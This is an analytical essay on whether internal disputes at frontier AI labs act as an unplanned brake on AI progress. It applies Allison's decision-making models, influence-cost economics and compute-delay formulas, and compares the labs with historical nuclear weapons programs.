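# Internal conflict in AI labs and state programs as an unplanned brake on frontier AI

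## The question and the theory behind it

In October 2026, three former OpenAI safety staff published a letter answering allegations about their firings. They had worked on the investigation of a hack involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. A week earlier, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) had used internal Slack messages to describe a fight in which staff prevailed over Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder.

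Large organizations have quarrels like these all the time. They matter more at OpenAI and its few rivals because these companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, and because people disagree sharply about how fast that work should go. Most proposals for slowing it involve a deliberate decision, but internal conflict could slow it without one if teams spend months fighting over computers, key people leave, or a launch waits on an approval that nobody will give. The question is whether this unplanned brake exists and how strong it is. Conflict might instead just move people and machines from one project to another, or even speed up the work, for example when researchers leave to found a competitor.

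Most writing about an AI race leaves out internal conflict. In the usual formal model, a few developers each choose how fast to go and how much to spend on safety. The first to reach some capability takes most of the prize, and each developer's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. People simplify in the same way when they write that "OpenAI wants" something or "China has decided" something. Political scientists call an organization treated this way, as one person with one set of goals, a unitary actor. The shortcut is useful, but it makes every delay look like a choice. It also leads analysts to look for the causes of a change of pace in the outside world, such as a rival's launch or a new law, when the cause may be that someone resigned.

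That can make a forecast badly wrong. American intelligence agencies once predicted a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, but the Soviet Union then built intercontinental missiles slowly. The political scientist Graham Allison pointed out that until 1960 the Soviet Ground Forces controlled the missiles, and they focused on Europe and had no interest in an intercontinental mission. They acquired enough medium-range missiles to destroy their European targets three times over. Allison offered this as an illustration and didn't test it against rival explanations, such as the trouble Soviet engineers had with their first long-range rockets. Still, an analyst who considered only what a rational Soviet state would want in a race with the United States would have misjudged how fast it would build intercontinental missiles.

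### Allison's three models

Allison set out his alternative in a conference paper, *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), which grew into a journal article and then the book *Essence of Decision* (1971). He examined how analysts explain events. To explain why the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962, analysts asked what goal it was pursuing and then showed how the missiles served that goal. Allison granted that this approach, the rational actor model, was useful for many purposes, and he proposed two other models to use alongside it.

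In the organizational process model, a government is a collection of large organizations, each of which does what it has trained to do. Leaders can choose among existing routines and change them slightly, but they can't get a new one quickly. The best guess about what an organization will do next is therefore a small variation on what it has been doing.

The governmental politics model, also known as bureaucratic politics, starts from individuals who each hold a post and some power and who disagree about what should happen. They bargain, form coalitions, misunderstand one another and run out of time, so the government may end up doing something none of them intended.

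Allison used a game of chess to explain the difference. An observer who sees only the moves on a screen will assume that one player is trying to win. After several games, the observer might suspect that a loose alliance of departments is playing, with one always moving the rook and another the bishop, each by its own routine. Or the observer might see Black give up a knight and gain nothing except that the black rook now guards the palace on that side of the board, and conclude that several people share control of the pieces and that one of them cares a good deal about the rook.

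The most relevant episode in Allison's account of the missile crisis is a delay. On October 4, 1962, the committee in charge of American spy flights decided to send a U-2 plane over western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles did not take place until October 14. In the meantime, the State Department pressed for something less risky, such as drones, while the Air Force and the CIA fought over whose pilots would fly. Some of the time was spent training Air Force pilots to use the CIA's planes. The two agencies had long quarreled over who owned U-2 intelligence, though neither opposed taking the photographs. The lost days mattered. President Kennedy later speculated that he would have chosen less prudently if the pictures had arrived a week after they did. Allison admitted that the details were sketchy, so it is uncertain how many of the ten days were lost to the quarrel.

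Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Defense Department, wrote at length about why people in the same government want different things. His best-known case is the subject of *The ABM Puzzle* (2006), the opening chapter of a book he wrote with Priscilla Clapp and Arnold Kanter. In September 1967 the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, gave a speech arguing that a missile defense against the Soviet Union would be futile because the Soviets would build more missiles. At the end he announced that the United States would deploy a light missile defense against China. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and leading senators promptly described it as the first step toward a big anti-Soviet system, and the early construction suggested they were right. These events make more sense if McNamara, the military and the President each wanted something different and each got part of what they wanted, because no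 single national purpose explains them.

Allison's politics model already included the idea that officials' positions tend to follow their posts, or "where you stand depends on where you sit", a slogan Allison credited to the political scientist Don K. Price. Halperin described the interests behind it in more detail. The head of a department has its budget, independence and morale to look after, and tends to see the national interest in whatever protects them. This is only a tendency. *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments* (Gelb and Halperin, 1972) listed personal interests, domestic politics and sincere beliefs about what is right alongside the interests of the organization. The missile crisis itself is a counterexample, since the military urged the use of force while McNamara, who oversaw the military, took a much more peaceful line.

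### A model released three months late

Suppose an AI company plans to release a new model in March and releases it in June.

An analyst using the rational actor model would look for why waiting benefited the company. Perhaps no rival was close, or the company's lawyers feared a lawsuit, or a better product in June was worth more than a worse one in March. The analyst would expect the company to bring the release forward as soon as a competitor launched something.

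Using the organizational process model, the same analyst would ask how long the last release took. Safety testing runs for a set number of weeks, the security review starts only after testing ends, and the team that reserves computers plans by the quarter. On this account, each step took about as long as usual, the March date was never realistic, and a rival's launch would change little, at least the first time.

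A governmental politics explanation identifies the people involved and what each of them wanted. In a hypothetical case, the head of product wanted to launch, the head of research wanted to keep the chips for training the next model, and the head of safety wanted another round of tests on one dangerous ability. The launch went ahead with fewer chips and therefore a smaller rollout, the head of safety got half of the tests, and the date slipped to June, which nobody had proposed. An analyst would predict the next delay by finding out which of the three still has the chief executive's trust.

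All three explanations fit a June release, so the delay can't be evidence of an unplanned brake until someone has ruled out the other two. Even if politics did cause the delay, the head of research may have used the chips during those three months to finish the next model sooner, so a late release doesn't necessarily mean slower progress.

### What a lab needs and who controls it

People in conflict can slow the work only if they control something it depends on, and at a frontier lab there are fairly few such things.

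The most expensive item is compute, the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train, test and run their models. Chip makers and cloud companies control the supply from outside. Inside the lab, a few executives divide it among training the next model, smaller experiments, safety tests and serving customers, and a chip in use for one of these can't do the others. It matters a lot whether one person makes these decisions. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* reports that he left in September 2026 after the company had more or less split his job among three executives. Splitting a job like that could speed up decisions in each part, but it could also mean that three people now have to agree.

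Few researchers have experience training the largest models. Companies can't make them stay, and each of them knows things that a replacement would take months to learn. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, described elite researchers leading a revolt at their own companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Labs also need money, which comes from investors, customers or a parent company such as Google's. OpenAI's sales were running at about $40 billion a year in August 2026, up from $24 billion at the end of 2025, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a value of up to $1 trillion, though the sale had probably slipped to 2027. These figures come from *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 of Financial Times reporting that relied on unnamed people familiar with the company. A company in that position has to keep paying customers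 happy, which gives the executives who look after them a strong claim on the chips.

The last item is permission, which is separate for training a model and for releasing it. Training mostly needs the consent of the lab's own leaders, since they hold the compute. A release may also need the consent of lawyers, a board or the safety staff. A veto point is anyone whose consent the work needs to continue. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team had the job of assessing whether models could cause severe or catastrophic harm. Several people told the Financial Times that the company dissolved the team in late July 2026 and moved its senior staff into existing teams to work on areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Asked about its reorganizations, of which there had been nearly six that year, OpenAI replied that it works at an unusual pace and isn't afraid to change its structure. Moving the assessors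 into other teams might remove a veto point or create several smaller ones, depending on who can still delay a launch.

Where safety staff have a veto, it is usually over release. While they hold up a launch, other people can usually keep working on making models more capable. So the most visible fights in a lab may be among those that affect its pace least.

### Why would a founder bargain?

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, admired *Essence of Decision* but concluded that its models needed substantial reformulation. They found it hard to tell what the models assume. Allison's text supports reading the players in the governmental politics model as either clever strategists or muddled humans. On the muddled reading, the model becomes difficult to distinguish from the organizational process model. Allison and Halperin later merged the two in *Bureaucratic Politics*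 (1972), which Bendor and Hammond thought was probably a step in the wrong direction. They also called the politics model "an analytical kitchen sink" because it has room for almost everything, down to differences in people's metabolism. The 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision* doesn't seem to have fixed these problems. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found conceptual problems from the first edition unresolved.

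This makes the theory hard to apply to AI labs. Every lab has rivalries and big egos, so internal politics can be used to explain any delay or any burst of speed. An explanation that fits both outcomes is not evidence of whether conflict slows AI development.

Bendor and Hammond also separated conflicts over goals from conflicts over beliefs. A safety researcher and a chief executive may both want to avoid serious harm but disagree about whether a particular model would cause it. They then have little to bargain over, but they can run another experiment to see who is right. The weeks this takes look more like ordinary caution than an unplanned brake. Outsiders can easily confuse the two kinds of conflict because people get just as angry about facts as about goals.

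Their most damaging question, though, is about hierarchy. Why would a president need to bargain with top officials whom he appoints, can order to act and can dismiss whenever he likes? In Allison's evidence on the missile crisis, they argued, Kennedy ended up with the option that he and his closest associates favored. *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner 1972) had made a similar point twenty years earlier. The president picks the players and sets the rules, Krasner wrote, and "at some point disagreement results in dismissal." He also argued that the most important channel in the government is access to the president, which the president controls.

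This describes several AI labs rather well if "founder" is substituted. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reports that Brockman telephoned the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, in August 2026 to tell her that her time at the company was ending. She had been there eight months. In an account relayed by 凤凰网, a person familiar with OpenAI's internal politics described executives competing for the attention of Sam Altman, its chief executive. OpenAI explained the recent departures as part of streamlining before the share sale. If a founder can end a dispute with a phone call, it seems a decent approximation after all to treat the company as a unitary actor with the founder's goals.

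But staff did make Brockman back down in the case that Lovely described, so the phone call doesn't always work. Bendor and Hammond give two reasons why a subordinate may have power over a boss, and one is outside support. Officials who fall out with a president can go to Congress. Researchers can go to the press or to rival labs that would hire them the same week, which may help them more than Congress helps officials. A salesperson has less of this support than a top researcher, so a founder has more power over the salesperson.

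The other reason is information. Gelb and Halperin tell how the CIA's leaders got President Kennedy to approve the 1961 landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. They stressed the plan's secrecy, which kept most of the skeptical experts out of the room, and they took their papers back after each meeting. When Kennedy worried about a complete failure, they assured him that the exiles were well trained as guerrillas and could always escape to the nearby mountains. In fact, fewer than a third of the men had any guerrilla training, and an almost impassable swamp lay between the beach and the mountains. Nobody bargained with Kennedy; he made the decision himself, on the facts he had. The head of an AI company is in a similar position when a team reports that a training run needs six more weeks, or that a model has passed its safety tests. This kind of influence causes no public quarrel, so reporters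 who depend on people willing to talk about quarrels will tend to miss it.

How much a leader controls also depends on how the leader chooses to run things and which issues the leader pays attention to. Tallo's University of Chicago dissertation on foreign policymaking contrasts George H. W. Bush, who trusted his officials and included them, with Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who centralized Turkey's institutions as his own power grew. Krasner thought that agencies make their own policy only where the president isn't paying attention. A 1975 study cited by Bendor and Hammond roughly supports this, finding that bureaucratic politics flourished when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view of it.

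This suggests that in a lab with a powerful founder, conflict should do the least damage to whatever the founder watches most closely, which is probably the training of the next big model. It should do more damage to side projects, shared infrastructure and anything that has to pass between teams. The exception is a fight among the people at the top, because no one above them can end it except a board that is willing to step in.

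## How to test whether a conflict slowed the work

If a model comes out in June instead of March, an analyst has to rule out strategic and routine reasons for the delay before blaming an internal conflict, and then show that the conflict slowed the lab's work and not only the release. Asking the questions in this order saves effort, because many disputes fail an early test and need no further analysis.

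1. Name the conflict and the parties. "Tension at OpenAI" is too vague. At least two people or teams must have wanted different things at a known time.
2. Name the resource or permission that the conflict affected: chips, skilled people, money or somebody's consent. A quarrel that touches none of these can be bitter and still leave the pace alone.
3. Separate capability work, which makes models able to do more, from release.
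4. Date the work, then estimate its counterfactual date, meaning when the lab would have finished without the conflict.
5. Ask whether someone in charge chose the slower pace as a policy. If so, it isn't an unplanned brake.
6. Ask whether the lab lost the work or moved it. Moving people or chips from one line of work to another without reducing the total is redirection.
7. Ask whether a rival filled the gap. A lab delay is how much later one developer reaches a capability, and a field delay is how much later anyone does.

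Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) relayed from The Information that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future compute contracts if revenue didn't grow faster. She and Altman also reportedly disagreed about when to sell shares to the public. These reports identify the parties and the resource, money for chips, but they don't show that the dispute slowed the work. That would take evidence of a contract that OpenAI signed late, or for fewer chips, because of Friar's doubts.

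### Dating work that outsiders can't see

Release dates are the easiest dates to find, but they are a poor guide to capability. In December 2026 Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. An earlier unreleased Anthropic model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's own researchers, while the best of the models Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with in *Anthropic Risk Report* scored 54.8%. He suggested several good reasons to hold such a model back, none of which requires internal conflict. It might be specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up competitors.

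The chips that a late launch frees for research may be numerous. Serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and research and training took the rest, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.)

The counterfactual date is harder to establish, since nobody observed it. Three rough substitutes are the lab's schedule from before the dispute, the time its previous model took, and rivals' progress over the same months. Schedules tend to be optimistic, so a lab can miss its own date by months without any conflict. The time taken by the previous model is a better baseline, and it also follows from Allison's organizational process model.

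Public test scores will show only a large delay. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the best models gained about 14 points a year between September 2024 and the middle of 2026. Its 90% range for GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model from April 2026, runs from about 159 to 165, a width equal to about five months of progress at that rate. A six-week delay would lower a score by less than two points. To detect one, an analyst needs evidence from inside the lab, such as the start date of a training run or a memo that reassigns chips.

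The choice of measure matters too. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of learning from text, and its loss measures how badly the raw model predicts text. Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, yet Anthropic's internal index puts them at 127 and 142.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). So a feud that crippled a pretraining team might hardly show in a general index if the reinforcement learning team made strong progress over the same period.

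The same article reports on an essay in which Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If their account is accurate, the people in charge chose this slowdown, so it fails step 5 however much arguing came before it. The limits Kaplan discusses, which labs would agree not to cross until they understood their models better, would also be policy.

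A pause that leaders adopt because their best researchers threaten to quit is harder to classify, since the conflict caused the slowdown but the leaders chose it. It seems best to count the pause as policy and record the pressure as its cause, because the leaders can extend or end it by another decision. A company that is late by accident may also call the delay caution afterwards. Documents from before the delay are the best check on that claim.

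In step 6, an idle chip counts as lost work, though idle chips are presumably rare when chips are this scarce. A chip moved from one training experiment to another counts as redirected work. A chip moved to safety tests or to serving customers is taken away from capability work, although the customers' money may buy more chips next year.

### How conflict slows work

A conflict can slow work by adding veto points, which Tsebelis (1995) calls veto players in *Decision Making in Political Systems*. In his theory, the status quo becomes harder to change as veto players multiply and their views move apart. It also becomes harder to change when each group is more united, presumably because an opponent can't win over part of the group.

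Tsebelis developed his theory to compare parliaments and presidencies, so applying it to a lab takes care. Veto players protect whatever happens by default. A release doesn't happen until people approve it, so one more skeptical approver slows it down. A training project that already has its chips continues until someone stops it, so if stopping it takes the consent of three executives, their disagreement keeps it going. A new safety committee that always agrees with the chief executive has no effect in either case.

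Lobbying the boss is another way to lose time. The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1990) used the term influence costs for what an organization loses when its members try to sway decisions for their private benefit. These losses consist of the working time people spend polishing their credentials, withholding information or finding out what is on the agenda, the bad decisions bosses make on distorted information, and the harm done by defenses against lobbying. For example, an organization may shut the affected people out of a decision and then lose what they know.

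This complicates the idea that a powerful founder limits the harm from conflict. Lobbying is worthwhile only if someone with authority can be persuaded, and the more that person can decide, the more there is to lobby about. Even a wise boss can't ignore it, as Milgrom and Roberts point out, because the lobbyists often hold information the boss needs. By this reasoning, a lab with no open feuds could still be losing a good deal of time to senior researchers writing memos to persuade the founder.

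*Influence Costs, Structural Inertia, and Organizational Change* (Schaefer, 1998) models firms in which lobbying creates harmful barriers to change, and the influence costs of a change rise with the firm's prospects. This would explain the common view that firms reform only after a crisis that threatens their survival. The leading AI labs have excellent prospects, so if the model applies to them, their influence costs would be high. These theories are about firms in general and can't be used to estimate how many weeks a lab loses.

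Conflict can also drive away the people the work depends on. Tenneco, then America's largest conglomerate, bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and resolved to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had paid its key people large bonuses tied to production, but a Tenneco executive insisted on one standard of pay for everyone. Within a year Tenneco had lost 34% of Houston's managers, 25% of its exploration staff and 19% of its production staff, and could no longer maintain Houston as a distinct unit. Milgrom and Roberts inferred that employees elsewhere in Tenneco may have coveted Houston's pay, or that executives may have seen a chance to cut it. Similar conditions exist in an AI lab when a few researchers earn far more than their colleagues.

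Finally, rival teams may build the same thing twice, such as two versions of the same training software, because neither will use the other's. This duplication is hard to distinguish from a sensible hedge, but the economics of weapons development offers a way to tell them apart.

### How conflict speeds work

Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, studied when the Air Force should pay for several competing designs at once. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes a numerical example that Nelson gave later. A prototype fighter costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 0.4 probability of being good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is poor and needs $100 million and 50 months.

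With one prototype, the expected time is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 months, and the expected cost is $90 million. With two, the chance that both are poor is 0.36, so the expected time drops to 50.8 months and the expected cost to $88 million. A third saves more time but raises the expected cost. Scherer objected that Nelson had left out the option of trying designs one after another. Trying up to three designs this way costs about $80 million but takes nearly 66 months.

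The saving depends on dropping the losing design. If the two teams are feuding and neither will give up, both designs go through full development, and the Air Force gets its fighter on the same expected date but now pays $180 million. If the teams have to share one workshop and each prototype takes 40 months instead of 20, the expected time rises to 70.8 months, which is slower than having one team. An AI lab with a fixed stock of chips may be closer to the shared workshop. Parallel teams should help when they try different ideas and somebody picks a winner early, but they should hurt when they split scarce chips or when the losing team has enough supporters to keep going.

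In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) thought that parallel projects were most clearly worthwhile when the advance was large, nobody knew which approach was best, and a prototype was cheap compared with the whole system. AI research often meets the first two conditions. Small experiments may meet the third, but two full-scale training runs probably wouldn't.

Competition can also break a standoff. Milgrom and Roberts describe a game in which two people each demand a share of a dollar, and both get nothing if their demands total more than a dollar. In one equilibrium, both demand the whole dollar and get nothing. If the two are a buyer and a seller, adding a second seller makes almost all the equilibria efficient. Similarly, if only one team at a lab knows how to run the training software, it can hold out for better terms while everyone waits. If a second team could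 do the job, even slightly worse, holding out is unlikely to get the first team better terms.

Dissenters may also leave and found a rival. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5 replaced OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at the top of Epoch's index in June 2026. Such a split takes people from the old lab but adds a competitor that can continue when the old lab stalls. How much that matters depends on how close behind the competitor is.

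### From a lab delay to a field delay

Suppose the leading lab would reach some capability in January and its nearest rival in March. A conflict holds the leader up for six months, until July. The rival still gets there in March, so the field is two months late. If the labs are independent,

field delay = the smaller of the leader's delay and the runner-up's lag.

If the conflict had delayed the leader by only one month, the leader would still have been first and the field would have lost one month. A conflict at the runner-up alone does not delay the field at the time, but it puts the runner-up further behind, so the leader's next delay can set the field back further.

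The lag between the leading labs is fairly small at the moment. In Epoch's index, Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro after 47 days, though their error ranges overlap so much that the two could be tied. The length of the lag also depends on whether a near tie counts as catching up. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on December 11, 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came within a tenth of a point of it eight weeks later. No other lab's model passed it until April 16, eighteen weeks after its release. By late November 2026, a newsletter, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave OpenAI and Anthropic the same model score, 174.

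Models whose weights anyone can download also limit how long a conflict can delay the field. They have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models?* estimated the gap at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The formula would then imply that even a conflict that stopped every closed lab at once would delay the field by less than a year.

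This surely understates the delay, because the labs aren't independent. Epoch AI points out that developers with less compute catch up partly by reproducing the leaders' innovations and by training on the output of their models, and they can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. If the rival in the example loses half a month for each month the leader loses, it arrives five months after January instead of two, and the field is delayed by five months. If the rival depends entirely on copying, the field loses the full six.

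Public scores also date releases, so the lag between unreleased models could be longer or shorter than it looks.

### What lost chips cost in time

Often a conflict doesn't stop the work but takes chips away from it. Suppose that a lab's compute grows g-fold every year and that a share f leaves capability work for good. What remains is 1 − f of what there would have been. The lab gets back to its old level when growth has made up the loss, which takes t years, where g to the power t equals 1/(1 − f). So

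delay in years = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g).

With f = 10% and g = 2.5, the delay is 0.105/0.916 = 0.115 years, or about six weeks. The lab stays six weeks behind for as long as the chips are gone, without falling further behind each year. If it gets the chips back after a month, it has lost about three days' worth of computing.

The table shows the delay in weeks for other values.

| Share lost (f) | g = 1.5 | g = 2.5 | g = 3 | g = 4 | g = 5 |
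|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 20% | 29 | 13 | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| 50% | 89 | 39 | 33 | 26 | 22 |

For a delay at one lab, that lab's own growth rate is a better choice for g than an industry-wide rate. Compute spending has been growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, while the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute for training the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The faster compute grows, the less delay a given diversion causes, so the same quarrel would cause a much longer delay in a year when the supply of chips grew more slowly. Growth in chip sales has already fallen from about sixfold in 2023, Epoch AI reports.

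Press reports usually give the share of a lab's total compute that was diverted, but f is a share of capability compute, so the reported figure may need converting. If half of a lab's chips serve customers and a tenth of all its chips leave research for some other use, research has lost a fifth of its chips. At g = 2.5, the delay is 13 weeks rather than the six that a tenth would give. In 2023 OpenAI also pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to safety work, but that compute soon became a much smaller part of its total.

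You can put the lab delays from this formula into the formula for the field. If the runner-up is seven weeks behind and doesn't copy, a leader that loses 10% of its chips at g = 2.5 delays the field by six weeks. If the leader loses half its chips, its own delay is 39 weeks, but the field's is only seven.

All this assumes that progress depends on compute alone. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) defends that assumption. It models the length of the software tasks that AI can complete as a function of training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Because compute and task length both grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, the paper derives that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of task length. In the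 model, a permanent cut of f in all research compute eventually produces exactly the delay in the formula, because the constants cancel. The cut takes some months to affect the algorithms, so a short diversion of compute causes less delay.

The evidence is modest, and the paper doesn't present it as decisive. Within each of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the models vary in compute but use the same algorithms, and task length rose with compute roughly as the theory predicts. The derivation also rests on the assumption that compute, not researchers, limits the search for better algorithms.

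Lost chips matter less if algorithms can improve without more compute. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to better algorithms. If those improvements needed no compute, the six weeks would shrink to between one week and two and a half. Some evidence supports leaning toward that extreme. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train. The largest run that Epoch knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about five times that. A staff member at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, also attributed much of the recent acceleration in AI research to getting more out of each chip, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But if algorithms matter that much, losing a few people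 who are good at finding them could be worse than losing a tenth of the chips, and the formula has no term for people.

### Common errors

Technical failures can cause quarrels, and people often then blame the quarrel for the failure. A training run goes badly, the teams blame each other, someone resigns, and press coverage begins with the resignation. So the order of events matters, and so does what fixed the problem. If the model started improving when an engineer found a bug, while the rivals still weren't speaking to each other, the conflict probably wasn't the cause. Conflict at one lab is also a weak explanation when several other labs hit the same obstacle in the same months.

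Another mistake is to trust the losing side's account. People who lost an argument and left are freer to talk and have a reason to say the company was wrong to ignore them. The winners have their own motives and usually describe the same events as streamlining. A memo written before anyone knew the outcome is better evidence than an interview afterwards. A claim that hurts the person making it is also stronger evidence, such as a safety researcher's admission that the disputed tests would have found nothing. The length of a claimed delay depends on what the source is comparing it with, since "we lost six months" often means six months against a schedule that nobody believed.

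The last error is to look only at disputes that became public. This resembles the bias that comes from choosing cases by their outcomes, on which Tsebelis refers to work by Barbara Geddes. Reporters write about quarrels that end in a firing or a stalled product, but rarely about two teams whose rivalry produced a better model on time, so a collection of press stories will make conflict seem to slow work more than it does. It will also miss quiet obstruction, where a manager answers every request two weeks late and nobody complains, which biases the count the other way. Collecting more stories from the same newspapers won't fix this. A better method is to list every major model that a lab built over some period and find out what delayed each one.

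## What nuclear weapons programs show

This test is easier to apply to nuclear weapons programs than to AI labs. An analyst rarely knows when an AI lab finished a piece of work or what happened inside the lab in the meantime. For a nuclear program, the date of the first test explosion is known, and historians have spent decades reading the files and interviewing the scientists. The programs were also expensive technical projects that relied on a small number of experts and on something scarce, so they are a fair place to try the test.

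The scarce ingredient in nuclear weapons was fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. A program can enrich uranium by separating this isotope from the nearly identical uranium-238, or it can use a reactor to turn some of the uranium-238 into plutonium and then extract the plutonium chemically. Producing fissile material usually takes most of a program's time and money.

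### Seventeen projects

Jacques Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) starts from a little-noticed decline in the speed and success rate of nuclear weapons projects. Seven states began dedicated projects before 1970: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Ten more states began projects between 1970 and 2010, and only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea succeeded, taking about 17 years on average. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria failed, and Iran's outcome was undecided when Hymans wrote.

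Most experts had expected the opposite, because the science was public and the technology was spreading. The economist Thomas Schelling predicted in 1976 that within 10 or 15 years even fairly unindustrialized countries would have little difficulty making a bomb.

Hymans took his list from a data set by the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, counting only states that "pursued" a bomb and not those that merely "explored" one. He measured each project from the leadership's decision to launch a dedicated effort until the first successful test, the deployment of untested weapons, or the state's decision to give up. He removed Argentina, which in his view never had a weapons project, and upgraded Yugoslavia to a pursuer because its ruler, Tito, had ordered a bomb in 1974. He also added Syria, whose project came to light only in 2007, and dated North Korea's success to 2009,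 treating its 2006 test as a failure. He warned that every such list is unreliable, though he found the same basic trends in the others.

Suppose that success had nothing to do with when a project began. Ten of the 17 succeeded, so the chance that all seven early projects would be among those ten is

(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (17 × 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11) = 0.6%.

The average times are much less reliable than the success rates. South Africa took 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29, and an average of three numbers that far apart means little.

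The 0.6% depends on which states are on the list. Hymans left out Nazi Germany, which he classed as only an explorer, and his list also omits wartime Japan. That is reasonable for his question of how efficiently a state builds a bomb once its leaders have decided to. It is a problem for a study of internal conflict, because a program that spends years in infighting and never gets a decision from its leaders drops out of the data. The table repeats the calculation with different lists and gives the chance of at least the observed number of early successes.

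| List of projects | Early successes | Later successes | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hymans's list | 7 of 7 | 3 of 10 | 0.6% |
| Without Iran | 7 of 7 | 3 of 9 | 1.0% |
| Counting Iran as a success | 7 of 7 | 4 of 10 | 1.7% |
| Without Yugoslavia and Syria | 7 of 7 | 3 of 8 | 1.9% |
| Adding Germany | 7 of 8 | 3 of 10 | 2.3% |
| Adding Germany and Japan | 7 of 9 | 3 of 10 | 5.1% |

The decline remains after all of these changes, although adding the two wartime losers weakens it a good deal. The calculation does not show what caused the decline.

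### Hymans's explanation

In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) blamed rulers for the failures of nuclear weapons programs. A weapons project needs thousands of educated people to do difficult work carefully and tell each other when something is wrong. He argued that they do this when managers give them ample resources, let them control their own work and win their emotional commitment, usually through national pride. When managers rely on greed and fear, he argued, scientists work less carefully, avoid attention and shift blame instead of reporting problems.

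Hymans traced the choice of management style to the state's institutions, borrowing two terms from the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, rules and an independent civil service make it hard for a politician to overrule engineers. In a "neopatrimonial" state, a ruler governs through personal loyalty, and officials expect him to interfere. Hymans predicted that the more such a ruler wants the bomb, the more he will meddle and the longer the program will take.

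Iraq is his main example. Saddam Hussein had put his leading nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, under house arrest for objecting to the jailing of a colleague. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam released Jafar and put him in charge of a weapons project. The scientists were angry about the raid and worked enthusiastically. In 1987 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over. He set impossible deadlines, made scientists compete by repeating work others had finished, and changed technologies in ways that made earlier work useless. He asked the head of the centrifuge team, Mahdi Obeidi, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and told him one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and in the rush the costly rotor cracked on its first test run. By the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had spent about a billion dollars over ten years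 and had made no highly enriched uranium.

Yugoslavia also failed to build a bomb. Tito started a nuclear program in the 1940s, but according to Hibbs (2013) in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, it was poorly organized and lost its scientists to the West. When Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, after India's first test, too few people remained who could build one.

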